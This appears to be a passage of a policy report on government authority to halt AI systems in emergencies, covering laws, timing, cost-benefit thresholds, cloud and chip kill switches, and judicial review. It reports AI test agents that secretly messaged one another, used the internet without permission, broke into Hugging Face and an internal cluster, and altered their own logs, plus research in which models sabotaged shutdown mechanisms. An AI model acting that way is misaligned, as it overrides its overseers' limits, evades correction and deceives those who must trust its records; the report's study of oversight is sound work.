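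Michelle Lopes Maldonado, in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, is more concerned about trust in American products. She argues that the June shutdown showed foreign customers that Washington can cut off American AI without warning, and that this helps Chinese developers, whose open-weight models no American official can recall. She still wants Congress to pass a law, which would guarantee written notice, a chance to respond, fixed deadlines and an appeal, and require officials to start with the mildest remedy that might work. For a jailbreak, they would tell the developer in confidence, give it a set time to repair the safeguards, and escalate only if that failed.

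Maldonado would allow an immediate shutdown where there is a credible risk of catastrophe. This exception is sensible, but the two sides in June disagreed about whether there was such a risk, so the law would also have to say who decides. She would also make officials show that the dangerous ability isn't already available from open-weight or foreign models. That test would have helped Anthropic, which had evidence that other models could find the same flaws, but making it an absolute condition would be a mistake. If several models could help someone make a biological weapon, each developer could defend itself by pointing to the others, and comparing them all would take days that officials might not have.

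### A specific law or a broad power?

A law written for AI would be much easier to defend in court. After the tariff ruling, a developer that sues over a power borrowed from another law can argue that Congress never mentioned shutting down a model. A specific law can also include exemptions for bystanders and a duty to preserve evidence, which borrowed powers lack. Companies could prepare for it in advance.

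The case for broad powers is that legislators are bad at predicting emergencies, and H.R. 9917 is an example. A draft dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, contained the exclusion for structured testing. The exclusion was still there when the sponsors introduced the bill. The Secretary could not correct this later, because the power to revise definitions covers companies and systems but not incidents.

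Broad powers let officials act immediately, as Commerce did in June and the British Treasury did with Landsbanki, but both orders hurt bystanders and caused anger abroad. A court might also take months to decide whether such an order was lawful, leaving the developer and its customers uncertain in the meantime.

New facts therefore cause problems under a specific law at the start of an emergency and under a broad one later. Congress could reduce the first problem by adding a narrow clause to a specific law. The clause would let the Secretary act against a danger as serious as those listed, even if nobody had foreseen it. The Secretary would have to give written reasons, and the action could last only a few days. The bill's "loss-of-control scenario" is broad, but it could not replace this clause because it would not cover a person misusing a model that works as its developer intended.

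## How fast must an AI emergency power work, and on what evidence?

Once officials know which AI system is dangerous, they may have only hours to stop it. But in July 2026, OpenAI took nine days from the first break-in at Hugging Face to work out that its own agents were responsible, and it had seen signs of trouble weeks before the break-in. Faster orders would have helped little unless officials had also received reports earlier. The evidence officials should wait for depends mostly on how much disruption the order would cause, so they need far less evidence to pause a test than to withdraw a model from everyone who uses it.

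### Nine days in July

OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. It had turned off their usual safeguards to see their full ability, and most of the agents were supposed to work alone and offline. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents began leaving messages for one another in May. Late that month an internal team noticed the messages and saw that agents were using the internet without permission.

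On June 27 a security monitor raised an alert. Staff traced it to a test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on July 7, and agents were online again by the next day. Between July 11 and July 13 they broke into Hugging Face and ran their own code on 41 of its servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

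Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using a system in which language models sort security signals from noise. The company removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, without knowing which model was behind the attack. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Meanwhile, the agents had moved on to OpenAI's internal network, where they gained full control of a research cluster on July 19. An alert that day prompted OpenAI to begin stopping the tests. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind, contacted Hugging Face, and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same attack.

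By the time anyone knew whom to order to stop the tests, OpenAI was already stopping them. An order on June 27 would have prevented the attack, and officials would have had two weeks to issue it, but only OpenAI had the evidence.

Stopping the model completely took even longer, although OpenAI was trying to stop its own system and there was no legal dispute over whether it had to. OpenAI ended all training and use of the main model on July 25, and four days later it found and shut down another version from the same family.

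### Flaws in PHP and WordPress

The emergency over PHP, a programming language behind some 70 percent of websites, developed differently. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) recounts that researchers found bugs in PHP in 2024, but its maintainers left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 another team used AI to turn the bugs into working attacks and told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language. Over several months, the foundation arranged for the largest web hosts to get the fixes before it published them on October 21. That day many operators, including government agencies and news organisations, took their own websites offline as a precaution, according to *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026).

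Accounts differ on how bad the attacks were. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to October 17 and reports "mass activity" soon after the patches came out. Whittaker saw no initial wave of mass hacks. Both could be right if most of the activity was scans and failed attempts. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. That is hard to settle because the early patches and precautionary shutdowns may be why so few websites were compromised.

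Attackers can move much faster. UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026) reports that in July, attackers were using a flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites, about 90 minutes after its makers published an emergency repair. Officials reportedly gave Anthropic the same amount of time in June to withdraw two models. Searchlight Cyber, the security company that found the flaw, says "weaponized" attacks came less than two days after the repair, but it was probably counting something more developed than first attempts.

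The table compares these incidents with the legal deadlines described earlier.

| Period | Length |
|---|---|
| WordPress repair published to first attacks | About 90 minutes |
| First known attacks on PHP to public repair | 4 days |
| First break-in at Hugging Face to identification of the source | 9 days |
| OpenAI's June alert to the break-in | 14 days |
| Commerce's letter to the shutdown of Fable 5 | Under 5 hours |
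| Judge's ruling on the takeover of a failing financial firm | 24 hours at most |
| Government's answer to a request for reconsideration under the AI Kill Switch Act | Up to 5 days |
| Company's report of an incident under the same bill | Up to 15 days |
| Time for a company to correct or withdraw a risky system under the EU AI Act | Up to 15 working days |

The reporting deadline matters most. If the bill had been law and had counted OpenAI's June alert as an incident, the company's report would have been due on July 12, the day after the break-in began. A 24-hour deadline would have given officials almost two weeks' warning. The WordPress attackers moved too fast for any legal deadline, but a stop order is unsuited to that kind of flaw because shutting down one AI model would not have repaired the software on other people's machines.

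### The cost of being wrong

Officials can stop a system that was safe, which cuts off its users for nothing, or they can leave a dangerous one running. If legislators demand stronger evidence, officials will make the first mistake less often and the second more often. One way to choose is to stop the system when the harm an order is likely to prevent exceeds what the order costs:

p × s × L > c × d

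Here p is the probability that the threat is real, s is the share of the harm the order would avert, L is the size of the harm, c is the cost of each day's stoppage, and d is the number of days.

The following figures are illustrative and don't describe any real model. Suppose a threat could do $50 billion of harm, a stop order would avert half of it, and each day of stoppage costs users and the developer $100 million. A five-day order is worth issuing if:

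p > ($100 million × 5) ÷ (0.5 × $50 billion) = 2 percent

For an order that lasts 18 days, as the controls on Fable 5 did, the threshold rises to 7.2 percent. These thresholds are low. Five-day orders would break even with only one real threat in 50, although developers subject to the other 49 orders would find that hard to accept.

But p can also be lower than it looks. The economists Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, warn that supervisors who scan a complicated financial system for threats would receive a very large number of mostly false alerts. Suppose an alarm catches 90 percent of dangerous events but also goes off in 5 percent of harmless ones. If one event in 100 is dangerous, the threat is real in about 15 percent of alarms, which is enough to justify either order. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, the threat is real in about 1.8 percent,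 which doesn't justify even the five-day order. Officials therefore need to know how often similar alarms have been false, which they can learn only by collecting reports in quiet times.

The formula compares a shutdown with doing nothing, but officials usually have milder options. Suppose that suspending a group of accounts would avert 40 percent of the harm for $5 million a day. A full shutdown would avert only another 10 percent of the harm, for another $95 million a day. Over five days, that extra cost is justified only if p is above 9.5 percent.

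It also treats s as fixed, although an order averts less harm the longer officials wait, especially if an agent is copying itself. And it leaves out losses that continue after the order ends, such as customers who never return, or flaws that go unfound because defenders couldn't use the model. Searchlight Cyber used an OpenAI model to find the WordPress flaw in about ten hours, for roughly $25 of computing. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that AI also found the PHP flaws before attackers did.

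The most dangerous gap is the lack of any check on L, the size of the possible harm. If an official claims that the harm could reach $1 trillion, the probability required for a five-day order falls to 0.1 percent, and almost any suspicion will meet that threshold. The law should require officials to give separate evidence for how likely the harm is and how large it could be.

### What should trigger an order?

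Harm that has already happened is the easiest trigger to prove, and the AI Kill Switch Act mostly relies on it. That trigger would have come too late in July. It works best when a known system has done damage and will probably do more.

A trigger based on imminent harm, as in South Korea's shutdown clause, lets officials act earlier. It would fit a case like the PHP flaws after October 17, when attackers were already trying to use them. It would be harder to apply to an agent misbehaving in a laboratory. In late May, for example, someone at OpenAI would have had to predict that agents leaving each other messages would attack another company six weeks later.

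Legislators could instead set the trigger at a measured capability, such as a score on a test of hacking skill. Developers would then know in advance whether a model would meet the trigger. But such a test measures what a model can do without safeguards, which may differ greatly from what the public product does. GPT-5.6 Sol, which already had customers, also took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to break into surrounding systems during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. This is the company's own figure for a single test. If it is roughly right, an order based on capability alone might have withdrawn GPT-5.6 from everyone for behaviour that its public version would rarely show.

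A failed safeguard often comes earlier than any of these. The agents' unauthorised use of the internet in May and the June jailbreak of Fable 5 were both safeguard failures. But safeguards fail constantly, mostly without consequence, so a law that let officials shut down a model after any failure would give them power over nearly every developer.

The best rule would probably let officials demand the records after any safeguard failure, but order a stop only if the failure also exposed an ability that tests had shown to be dangerous, or if serious harm was imminent. OpenAI's June alert would have met the standard for a stop, because an experimental model with strong hacking skills had escaped some of its controls. The Fable 5 case is less clear because the two sides disagreed about what the jailbreak had exposed, though that would have been the right question to argue about under this rule.

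### Automatic triggers

Danielsson and Uthemann argue that financial authorities will have less time for judgement as banks hand more decisions to AI. Central banks often prefer to decide case by case so they can target their help and avoid encouraging recklessness. But if AI systems sell at the first sign of trouble, a crisis that once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours. The two economists therefore want central banks to set up lending facilities in advance, with published rules that trigger support immediately.

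Such a facility might never have to lend. If the central bank is known to step in once prices fall by a certain amount, trading systems gain nothing from a strategy that pays off only if prices fall further. Danielsson and Uthemann admit that firms could exploit a badly designed facility. Their forecast is also partly a guess, because no notable crisis of this kind had happened when they wrote, and they reasoned from crashes that older trading algorithms had caused.

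Their argument supports automatic lending much better than automatic shutdowns. They doubt that a kill switch would work in most financial crises, since turning off one trading system could leave transactions unfinished and disrupt the others unpredictably. AI also has no public measure of danger comparable to a price. If officials published one, people and perhaps AI systems would learn to stay just below the level that triggered a shutdown. The economists cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once authorities use it for control.

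Automatic rules make more sense for a test inside a company, where stopping costs little. Suppose that pausing a test for a day costs $1 million and could avert half of a $1 billion harm. The pause is worthwhile if the chance of that harm is above 0.2 percent. On June 27 the on-call staff had to judge the case for themselves and got it wrong. A rule to stop the test after any unauthorised internet access would have removed that decision in May. It would also have stopped many harmless runs, which OpenAI could have restarted after a check.

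For a model with millions of users, an official should make the decision. The law could still require the official to decide within a few hours and give written reasons either way.

### Who has the evidence?

OpenAI controlled most of what outsiders could learn about the July attack. Its first disclosure did not say what data the agents had reached or how long they had had access before anyone noticed, The Record reported. The full account came five weeks later, on August 26. OpenAI also asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the episode, but only the period from July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune (2026). That period leaves out the June 27 decision to let the test continue, which an official would most want to understand. OpenAI disclosed that decision, its most important mistake, in its own report, but the public has no other account of it.

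A developer may also not realize what its own teams have found. The people who led OpenAI's response in early July did not grasp the importance of the agents' messages, although another team had seen some in May. An official who called on July 5 to ask whether the agents were working together might have received a sincere but wrong answer. Officials should therefore have a right to see the developer's records, including past alerts and any decision not to stop.

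Officials would also need to check the developer's records, because OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter the logs of their own work. Hugging Face had an independent record of more than 17,000 events, and the source was identified from the overlap between the two companies' evidence. An emergency law should let officials collect records from the developer, the victim and the cloud company, and combine them quickly. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, which may help to decide who was at fault but came a month too late to help stop the incident.

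People who bring evidence to the government have their own interests. Danielsson and Uthemann expect banks to exaggerate a crisis to get help, and suggest that authorities ask several firms' AI systems the same question and compare the answers. A developer facing a stop order has an incentive to play down the danger, while a competitor might exaggerate it. Comparison would help here too. A government laboratory could have run Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with other models before the June order, if it had the staff and access.

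### Before the next weekend

An AI emergency office that closed on weekends would have missed much of what happened in July. OpenAI's three main alerts, on June 27, July 5 and July 19, all came on weekends. The intruder also spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day. American officials also worked over weekends in 2008, but with staff who already knew the firms.

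A government would also need its own tools. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and did in hours what would usually have taken days. It advises others to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need one. This preparation matters even more for a government, which might otherwise depend on the model it is about to switch off.

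Drills would be an inexpensive way to reveal other gaps. Officials and a developer could rehearse an alert on a Saturday night to find out who can authorise a stop, how quickly they can move hospitals to an older model, and whether the company can locate every running copy. OpenAI's staff reported on July 23 that they had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the attack, then found another version six days later. They might have found it sooner with a rehearsal.

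Several agencies should take part, because the law may slow them down more than the technology. Danielsson and Uthemann see no technical obstacle to connecting financial authorities directly to private AI systems. They worry more about access to data, which authorities are reluctant to share with each other and sometimes between their own divisions. They also stress that any such arrangement must be in place before a crisis.

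A standing AI team would spend most of its time between emergencies, but it could use that time to test new models and read incident reports, which would teach it how often an alarm means real danger. The PHP case shows the value of patient work before an emergency. Whittaker says the months of quiet coordination probably protected many servers, though he adds that the flaws were hard to exploit and that everyone was lucky.

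## What must an order reach for an AI system to stop?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department's order took Fable 5 offline within hours. The same order might not have stopped an agent already breaking into computers, because the model is only one part of an agent and several companies may control the rest. An order to a cloud company could stop an agent whose operator refused to cooperate, but no AI law now in force provides for such an order. No order can recall weights that people have downloaded or undo what an agent has already done. A sudden stop can also harm hospitals and others that depend on the model, so developers and cloud companies should agree before release on how to shut it down.

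### Six places to halt an agent

An AI model can send an email only by writing a request to an ordinary computer program, which holds the account's password and sends the email. The program and the model usually run on different firms' servers. Perez lists six points at which someone could halt such a system.

| Where to halt it | Who usually controls it | What a halt achieves | What can continue |
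|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Developer | No new output | The program may carry out instructions it already has |
| Connections to tools and services | The organisation using the agent | The agent loses a tool | The program may try again or find another tool |
| The program's server | The organisation using the agent, or a cloud company | The program stops | Someone can restart it elsewhere, and the model still serves everyone else |
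| The model's servers | Developer | The model stops answering | The program keeps running |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | New buyers can't get chips | Owners keep using the chips they have |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | All the equipment there stops | Effects on other systems remain, and records may be lost |

The column on control is too simple for a rented data centre, where the cloud company can switch off the model's servers without the developer's help.

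Suppose an agent has prepared 500 fraudulent payments. If the developer withdraws the model, the program running the agent may still send them, and it might switch to another developer's model for its next steps. Revoking the agent's bank password would stop the payments at once, but the agent could then try a different account. To end the incident, officials might have to revoke the passwords, then stop the program, then cut off the model. Perez found no law that provides for halts at several points together or sets their order.

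Perez notes a place to intervene in the July attack that is not on the list of six. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through a shared store of software components that they should have been able to read but not change. Closing that channel might have made the attack harder to organise, even with every agent still running.

A halt should not depend on the agent's cooperation. Perez describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs to finish a task, even when told to allow the shutdown. These tests were artificial, and the rate was about 16 percent in a separate set of more realistic scenarios. A company can revoke a password regardless of what the model writes. Agents can also obey too readily. In one case, an agent shut itself down and deleted its files because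 a stranger had changed his display name to match its owner's. Anyone who receives a stop order therefore needs a way to check that it is genuine.

### What was missing in past incidents

Perez's study of 1,213 incidents helps show whether people lacked the means to stop a harmful system or lacked the legal authority to do so. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex coded the incidents separately, and Perez resolved their disagreements under rules fixed in advance. The system was stopped in 241 incidents. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 of them, government agencies ordered the stop in 58, and courts ordered it in 41. Platforms or cloud providers cut off the system in 34, and automatic cut-offs stopped it in the other 32.

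Nobody stopped the system in the remaining 972 incidents, or about 80 percent. In 340 of those, someone had a way to stop it but didn't use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but the necessary legal authority (506 cases) or technology (126 cases) was missing.

An emergency power would not have solved all 506 cases. Many involve deepfakes or other false content, where requiring platforms to remove the material would be more useful. Another involves COMPAS, a program that American courts used for years in bail and sentencing decisions despite documented errors. It needed a proper review, and there was no single moment when an official should have switched it off.

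The pattern reverses for agents. Of the 35 incidents in this group that involved highly autonomous systems, 30 lacked the technology to stop the system. Most of those 30 involved vehicles or robots, and only six involved software agents, so the study provides very little evidence about incidents like the one in July.

The split between legal and technical gaps is also uncertain. In about 80 percent of cases the two models agreed on what had stopped a system, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60 percent, and Perez has no agreement figure for the split itself. The coding rules classed harms from AI-generated content on platforms as legal gaps, although no reliable technology exists to screen such content in advance. Perez rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed five. The database records reported harms, so it probably misses many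 systems that someone stopped before they hurt anyone.

### Cutting off the computing power

A cloud company can suspend a customer's compute by closing the account, which Heim and colleagues call "highly feasible". In 2024 they judged that the company could not yet stop one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data.

A cloud company has its customers' names, payment details and internet addresses, though customers can fake some of these. It also knows which chips they rent and for how long, which is very hard to fake, and it can measure electricity use and the traffic between machines.

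Researchers have recently learned to infer more from electricity use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used 930 five-second recordings of the power drawn by a single Nvidia chip to tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 percent accuracy. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested a detection method on simulated readings for a whole data centre. The method detected at least 96 percent of training runs when nobody tried to hide them, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases. An operator who varied the amount of work in each step could hide training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87 percent of such runs.

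These methods would help inspectors enforce a ban on training, but they are much less useful in an emergency. They distinguish training from inference, but an agent attacking a company and a hospital's assistant both use inference. A day of observation may also be too long to wait. Officials would need other evidence, such as the victim's records of where the attack came from, to name an account or a group of machines in the order.

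If criminals have rented servers to run an agent, suspending their cloud account affects almost nobody else, but suspending the whole account of a developer that serves millions of people from it is as disruptive as withdrawing the model. Officials could instead tell the cloud company to stop particular machines, or to slow the work while they investigate. Several customers may share one physical machine, so an order should normally stop the suspect's software and leave the machine running.

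A customer can also move to another cloud company or divide its work among several. An order might therefore have to go to all the large providers at once, with enough information for them to recognise the customer under another name. Voluntary cooperation can be fragile. Security firms, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain the Conficker computer worm, which began to spread in 2008, but a participant later said that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

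None of the 40 laws, standards and policies in Perez's survey covers the servers, processors or power supply. Most treat AI as a product or service and place duties on the companies that make or use it. Export controls cover who may buy a chip but not how the buyer runs it. President Biden's rescinded 2023 order came closer, because it required cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models, but it mainly provided information. The AI Kill Switch Act would let officials give orders to the company offering the AI system, but not to a separate cloud provider.

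A cloud company might still act on an informal request, but without a legal order it would risk a lawsuit from the customer it cut off. Perez proposes letting officials issue orders to cloud companies, model hosts and the services that connect agents to their tools. Each order would have to identify the activity to be stopped and limit disruption to other users. This would fill the gap if officials could identify the activity in time.

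### Chips that need permission to run

Some researchers want to build the stopping mechanism into the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence that unlocks a set amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or slows until its operator obtains another licence. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of small security circuits in each chip. Each circuit would check the licence independently and block an essential function if the licence had run out, so a thief could not get the chip working by defeating just one circuit.

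A refusal to renew would take effect only when the current licence expired, so a dangerous system with a week-long licence might run for up to seven more days. A one-day licence would be better in an emergency, but a fault in the licensing service could then halt every chip that depended on it within a day, including those in hospitals. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that people might forge licences, and that the scheme needs an authority everyone trusts to renew them.

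Getting countries to trust hardware controls may be the hardest part. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that many countries would reject a system that let one government disable their computers. Sharing the decision among several governments would reduce this objection but slow an emergency order. Ansari also cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the controls, and another four years to spread them widely. The controls could help with emergencies in the 2030s, but officials need another method for the chips already in use.

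### What no order can reach

Once a developer has published a model's weights, officials could slow new downloads by ordering a website to remove the file, but they could not delete the copies people already have. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, limits on publication are technically easy, while monitoring of consumer computers and models that run only on particular hardware are far from ready. So a government worried about an open-weight model has to act before its release. But defenders benefit from open weights too, as Hugging Face did when it analysed the July attack.

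An American order could probably reach an American cloud company's servers abroad through the company, but it would not bind a foreign company with no business in the United States. Courts also disagree about how far orders should extend abroad. Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order making Google remove search results worldwide, while the European Union's highest court declined to require worldwide removal in a privacy case. A developer whose model runs in several countries could face conflicting orders.

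Stopping an agent also can't reverse what it has already done, such as moving money out of an account or shutting down a water plant. Perez suggests delaying the most dangerous actions so that someone has time to intervene. For example, a bank could hold large transfers, and a company could keep deleted files recoverable. Institutions would also store essential records where the agent could not alter them. These measures would work even if officials never learned of the incident, and they would probably protect against a fast agent better than any order.

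### Did the June order drive customers away?

*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues, as Maldonado does, that the June order pushed foreign customers toward models beyond Washington's reach. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2 and advertised it as free of borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model the next day, and the Japanese company Sakana promoted a new model as carrying no risk of export controls. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers to use open weights to "control their fate".

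This is good evidence that competitors saw a chance to win customers, but it doesn't show that many customers switched. Z.ai could not have built its model overnight, so the order could have affected only the timing and advertising of the release. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, to about 61 percent among its top models in 2026. That growth began in late 2024, long before the order, and lower prices also contributed to it. Graylin and Rosenwasser don't compare what Anthropic's foreign customers bought before and after June, which would be the best evidence.

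Their concern is still reasonable. When a hospital or bank chooses its main supplier for the next five years, it will consider whether the US government might cut it off, even if it did not switch suppliers in June. Narrower orders with exemptions for allies would give it less reason to worry.

### When the stop does the damage

Heim and colleagues warn that an attack on a widely used model could shut down dozens of critical services across a country. An official order to withdraw the same model could have a similar effect. Perez compares the problem to a chemical plant, where suddenly cutting the power can cause the explosion that operators want to prevent, so they have to shut the plant down in stages.

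A hospital that uses AI to summarise records can go back to summarising them by hand, though more slowly. Losing the AI is more dangerous if the hospital has reduced its staff or no longer keeps the information in a form people can use. American rules already require hospitals to plan for emergencies such as computer failures, but Perez found none that requires them to be able to work without AI. Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an interruption, enough to decide which patients need care first, authorise payments or keep water flowing. This would cost money, but it would also protect them when a model fails for ordinary reasons.

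Cyber defence is a harder case because the people who need the model most may be fighting the incident that led to the order. Officials could exempt a list of known defenders, as Commerce did with Mythos 5 after two weeks. With a list drawn up in advance, Commerce could have done so on the first night. The exemption should not apply when the model is out of control, since a trusted user cannot make such a model safe.

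### Living wills for AI models

The Dodd-Frank Act makes the largest banks prepare for a similar problem. They must write resolution plans, often called living wills, that explain how they could go through bankruptcy without causing a wider crisis. The Fed and the FDIC review the plans and can restrict a bank that fails to fix an inadequate plan. In 2016 they rejected the plans of five of the biggest American banks. When Wells Fargo's revised plan also fell short, they temporarily barred it from setting up international banking units or buying non-bank subsidiaries.

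A shutdown plan for an AI model could work in much the same way. Before release, the developer would list every place the model runs, who can switch it off there and how long that takes. It would also name the customers who need a warning or a replacement, the records to save and the order of the steps. Perez would make such a plan binding on every company whose help is needed to stop the model. A developer's own plan is of little use if its cloud provider has never agreed to it.

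Living wills also show the limits of planning. In March 2023 the Swiss authorities had a plan for winding down Credit Suisse, but they arranged its sale to UBS over one weekend instead. Officials may reject a plan that looks too risky in the crisis, and they can hardly practise the failure of a real bank.

A developer can practise much of its plan for stopping a model. It could hold drills with officials, and it could also withdraw the model from a small group of volunteers, move them to an older version and measure how long this takes. Regulators should require such tests before release and again when the model moves to a new cloud provider, because a plan that omits one provider could leave the model running there.

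## How should an AI emergency order be reviewed, ended and paid for?

American officials may close a business before its owner gets a hearing if the danger is urgent and the owner can challenge the closure afterwards. A developer that received a letter like the one Commerce sent Anthropic in June would have no guaranteed hearing, no expiry date for the order and probably no compensation if the order was a mistake. A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would fix much of this, but an order as short as the June one might still end before a judge could consider it.

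### Acting first and hearing the owner later

In October 1906, Chicago food inspectors demanded 47 barrels of poultry from a cold storage company. They said the poultry had gone bad and they intended to destroy it. The company insisted that the poultry was sound and refused to hand it over. By the company's account, the officials then stopped all business at its warehouse, which held about $2 million of goods. The company argued that a court should decide whether the food was bad before anyone destroyed it.

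The company lost in *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908). The U.S. Supreme Court held that a city may destroy unwholesome food without notice or a hearing, even if the food would keep long enough to hold one. But the owner could sue afterwards, and the inspectors' verdict would not bind the court. The inspectors would have to prove that the food was unfit, and somebody would have to pay if it was not.

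Courts now apply a more flexible test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). They weigh the owner's interest, the risk of a mistake, how much an earlier hearing would reduce that risk, and the government's need to act without one. Suspending an AI model before a hearing is easier to justify than destroying food, because a suspension is much easier to reverse. The developer keeps the weights and can restore service within hours. But the case for an earlier hearing is stronger when the evidence is harder to judge. Inspectors can see whether poultry is rotten, whereas the two sides in June disagreed about what the jailbreak of Fable 5 proved. When the evidence is that unclear, even a two-hour meeting between the government's engineers and the developer's could prevent a serious mistake.

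### The Anthropic and Pentagon dispute

Two courts disagreed in 2026 about whether officials could act before hearing from Anthropic. The case arose because the Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses" of Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply the model.

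Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with the company, even on unrelated work.

In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on August 27 that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo, which officials wrote after they had taken two of the three actions at issue. The memo relied largely on the claim that Anthropic could access models already running on military systems. The government later conceded that the company had no such access and that its technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The only remaining justification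 was a lack of trust, which the memo attributed mainly to Anthropic's conduct in the press. Lin also held that the company should have had a hearing first, because the government had shown no urgency.

The Pentagon had also excluded Anthropic under a different law, and the challenge to that exclusion went straight to a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit. On September 25, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of the three judges upheld the exclusion. They noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had sometimes blocked tasks for government users, and that the Pentagon could not be sure the model would work as needed in a military operation. In their view, the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions. They also found the procedure fair, because the Pentagon had promptly explained its decision and then let the company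 respond. The law in that case allows officials to delay notice when "an urgent national security interest" requires immediate action.

The two rulings partly concern different measures. The D.C. Circuit reviewed the government's choice of its own suppliers, which a government may make. Lin also reviewed a ban on contractors' private business, which looks much more like a punishment. Lin's account of the motive is more convincing, because Trump and Hegseth had publicly attacked the company's politics and "arrogance" before the Pentagon had written down a security case.

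Both rulings could still change. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought in late November that the court would probably agree. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the government was likely to appeal Lin's ruling.

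An order to withdraw a model from everyone goes far beyond choosing a supplier, so judges should give officials less benefit of the doubt than the D.C. Circuit gave the Pentagon. But judges can't rely on finding proof of a bad motive, because more careful officials would not announce theirs on social media, as Trump and Hegseth did.

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) proposes that Commerce's export-control bureau should be able to restrict a model only after CAISI, the department's AI testing centre, has assessed the danger and issued a written finding. This safeguard would make a purely political order harder to issue, although both offices answer to the same Secretary. CAISI also lacks money and a confirmed director, and developers may tell its testers less if their answers could lead to a shutdown.

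### Does the First Amendment protect a model's answers?

Anthropic's claim concerned its own public statements. A developer could go further and argue that its model's answers are speech and that a shutdown blocks them in advance. American courts very rarely allow the government to block speech in advance.

Earlier cases partly support each side. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which also involved export controls, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. But in 2025 a judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI was not prepared at that early stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech. The 2026 rulings did not settle the question, and Lin expressly left aside Anthropic's arguments about content and viewpoint discrimination. An order aimed at a model's ability to break into computers would have a much better chance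 in court than one aimed at the opinions in its answers.

### How review and expiry rules differ

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has more detailed rules on review than the other U.S. House bill that would let officials stop a model. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement but would need a full written finding to make it final.

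The table compares these rules with those of the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) and some older emergency powers. One of the older powers, in the Clean Air Act, lets the environmental regulator issue an immediate order if going to court first would be impracticable, as Perez explains.

| Power | Who reviews an order | Does it continue meanwhile? | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC emergency order, as in 2008 | A federal appeals court | Yes, unless judges find it unlawful after a hearing | After 10 business days, or up to 30 calendar days if extended |
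| Dodd-Frank liquidation | A judge, within 24 hours and before a contested takeover; then an appeals court | The takeover continues during the appeal | After three years, with limited extensions |
| Clean Air Act order | A federal court, at the latest when the government sues to prolong it | Yes | After 60 days, unless the government has sued |
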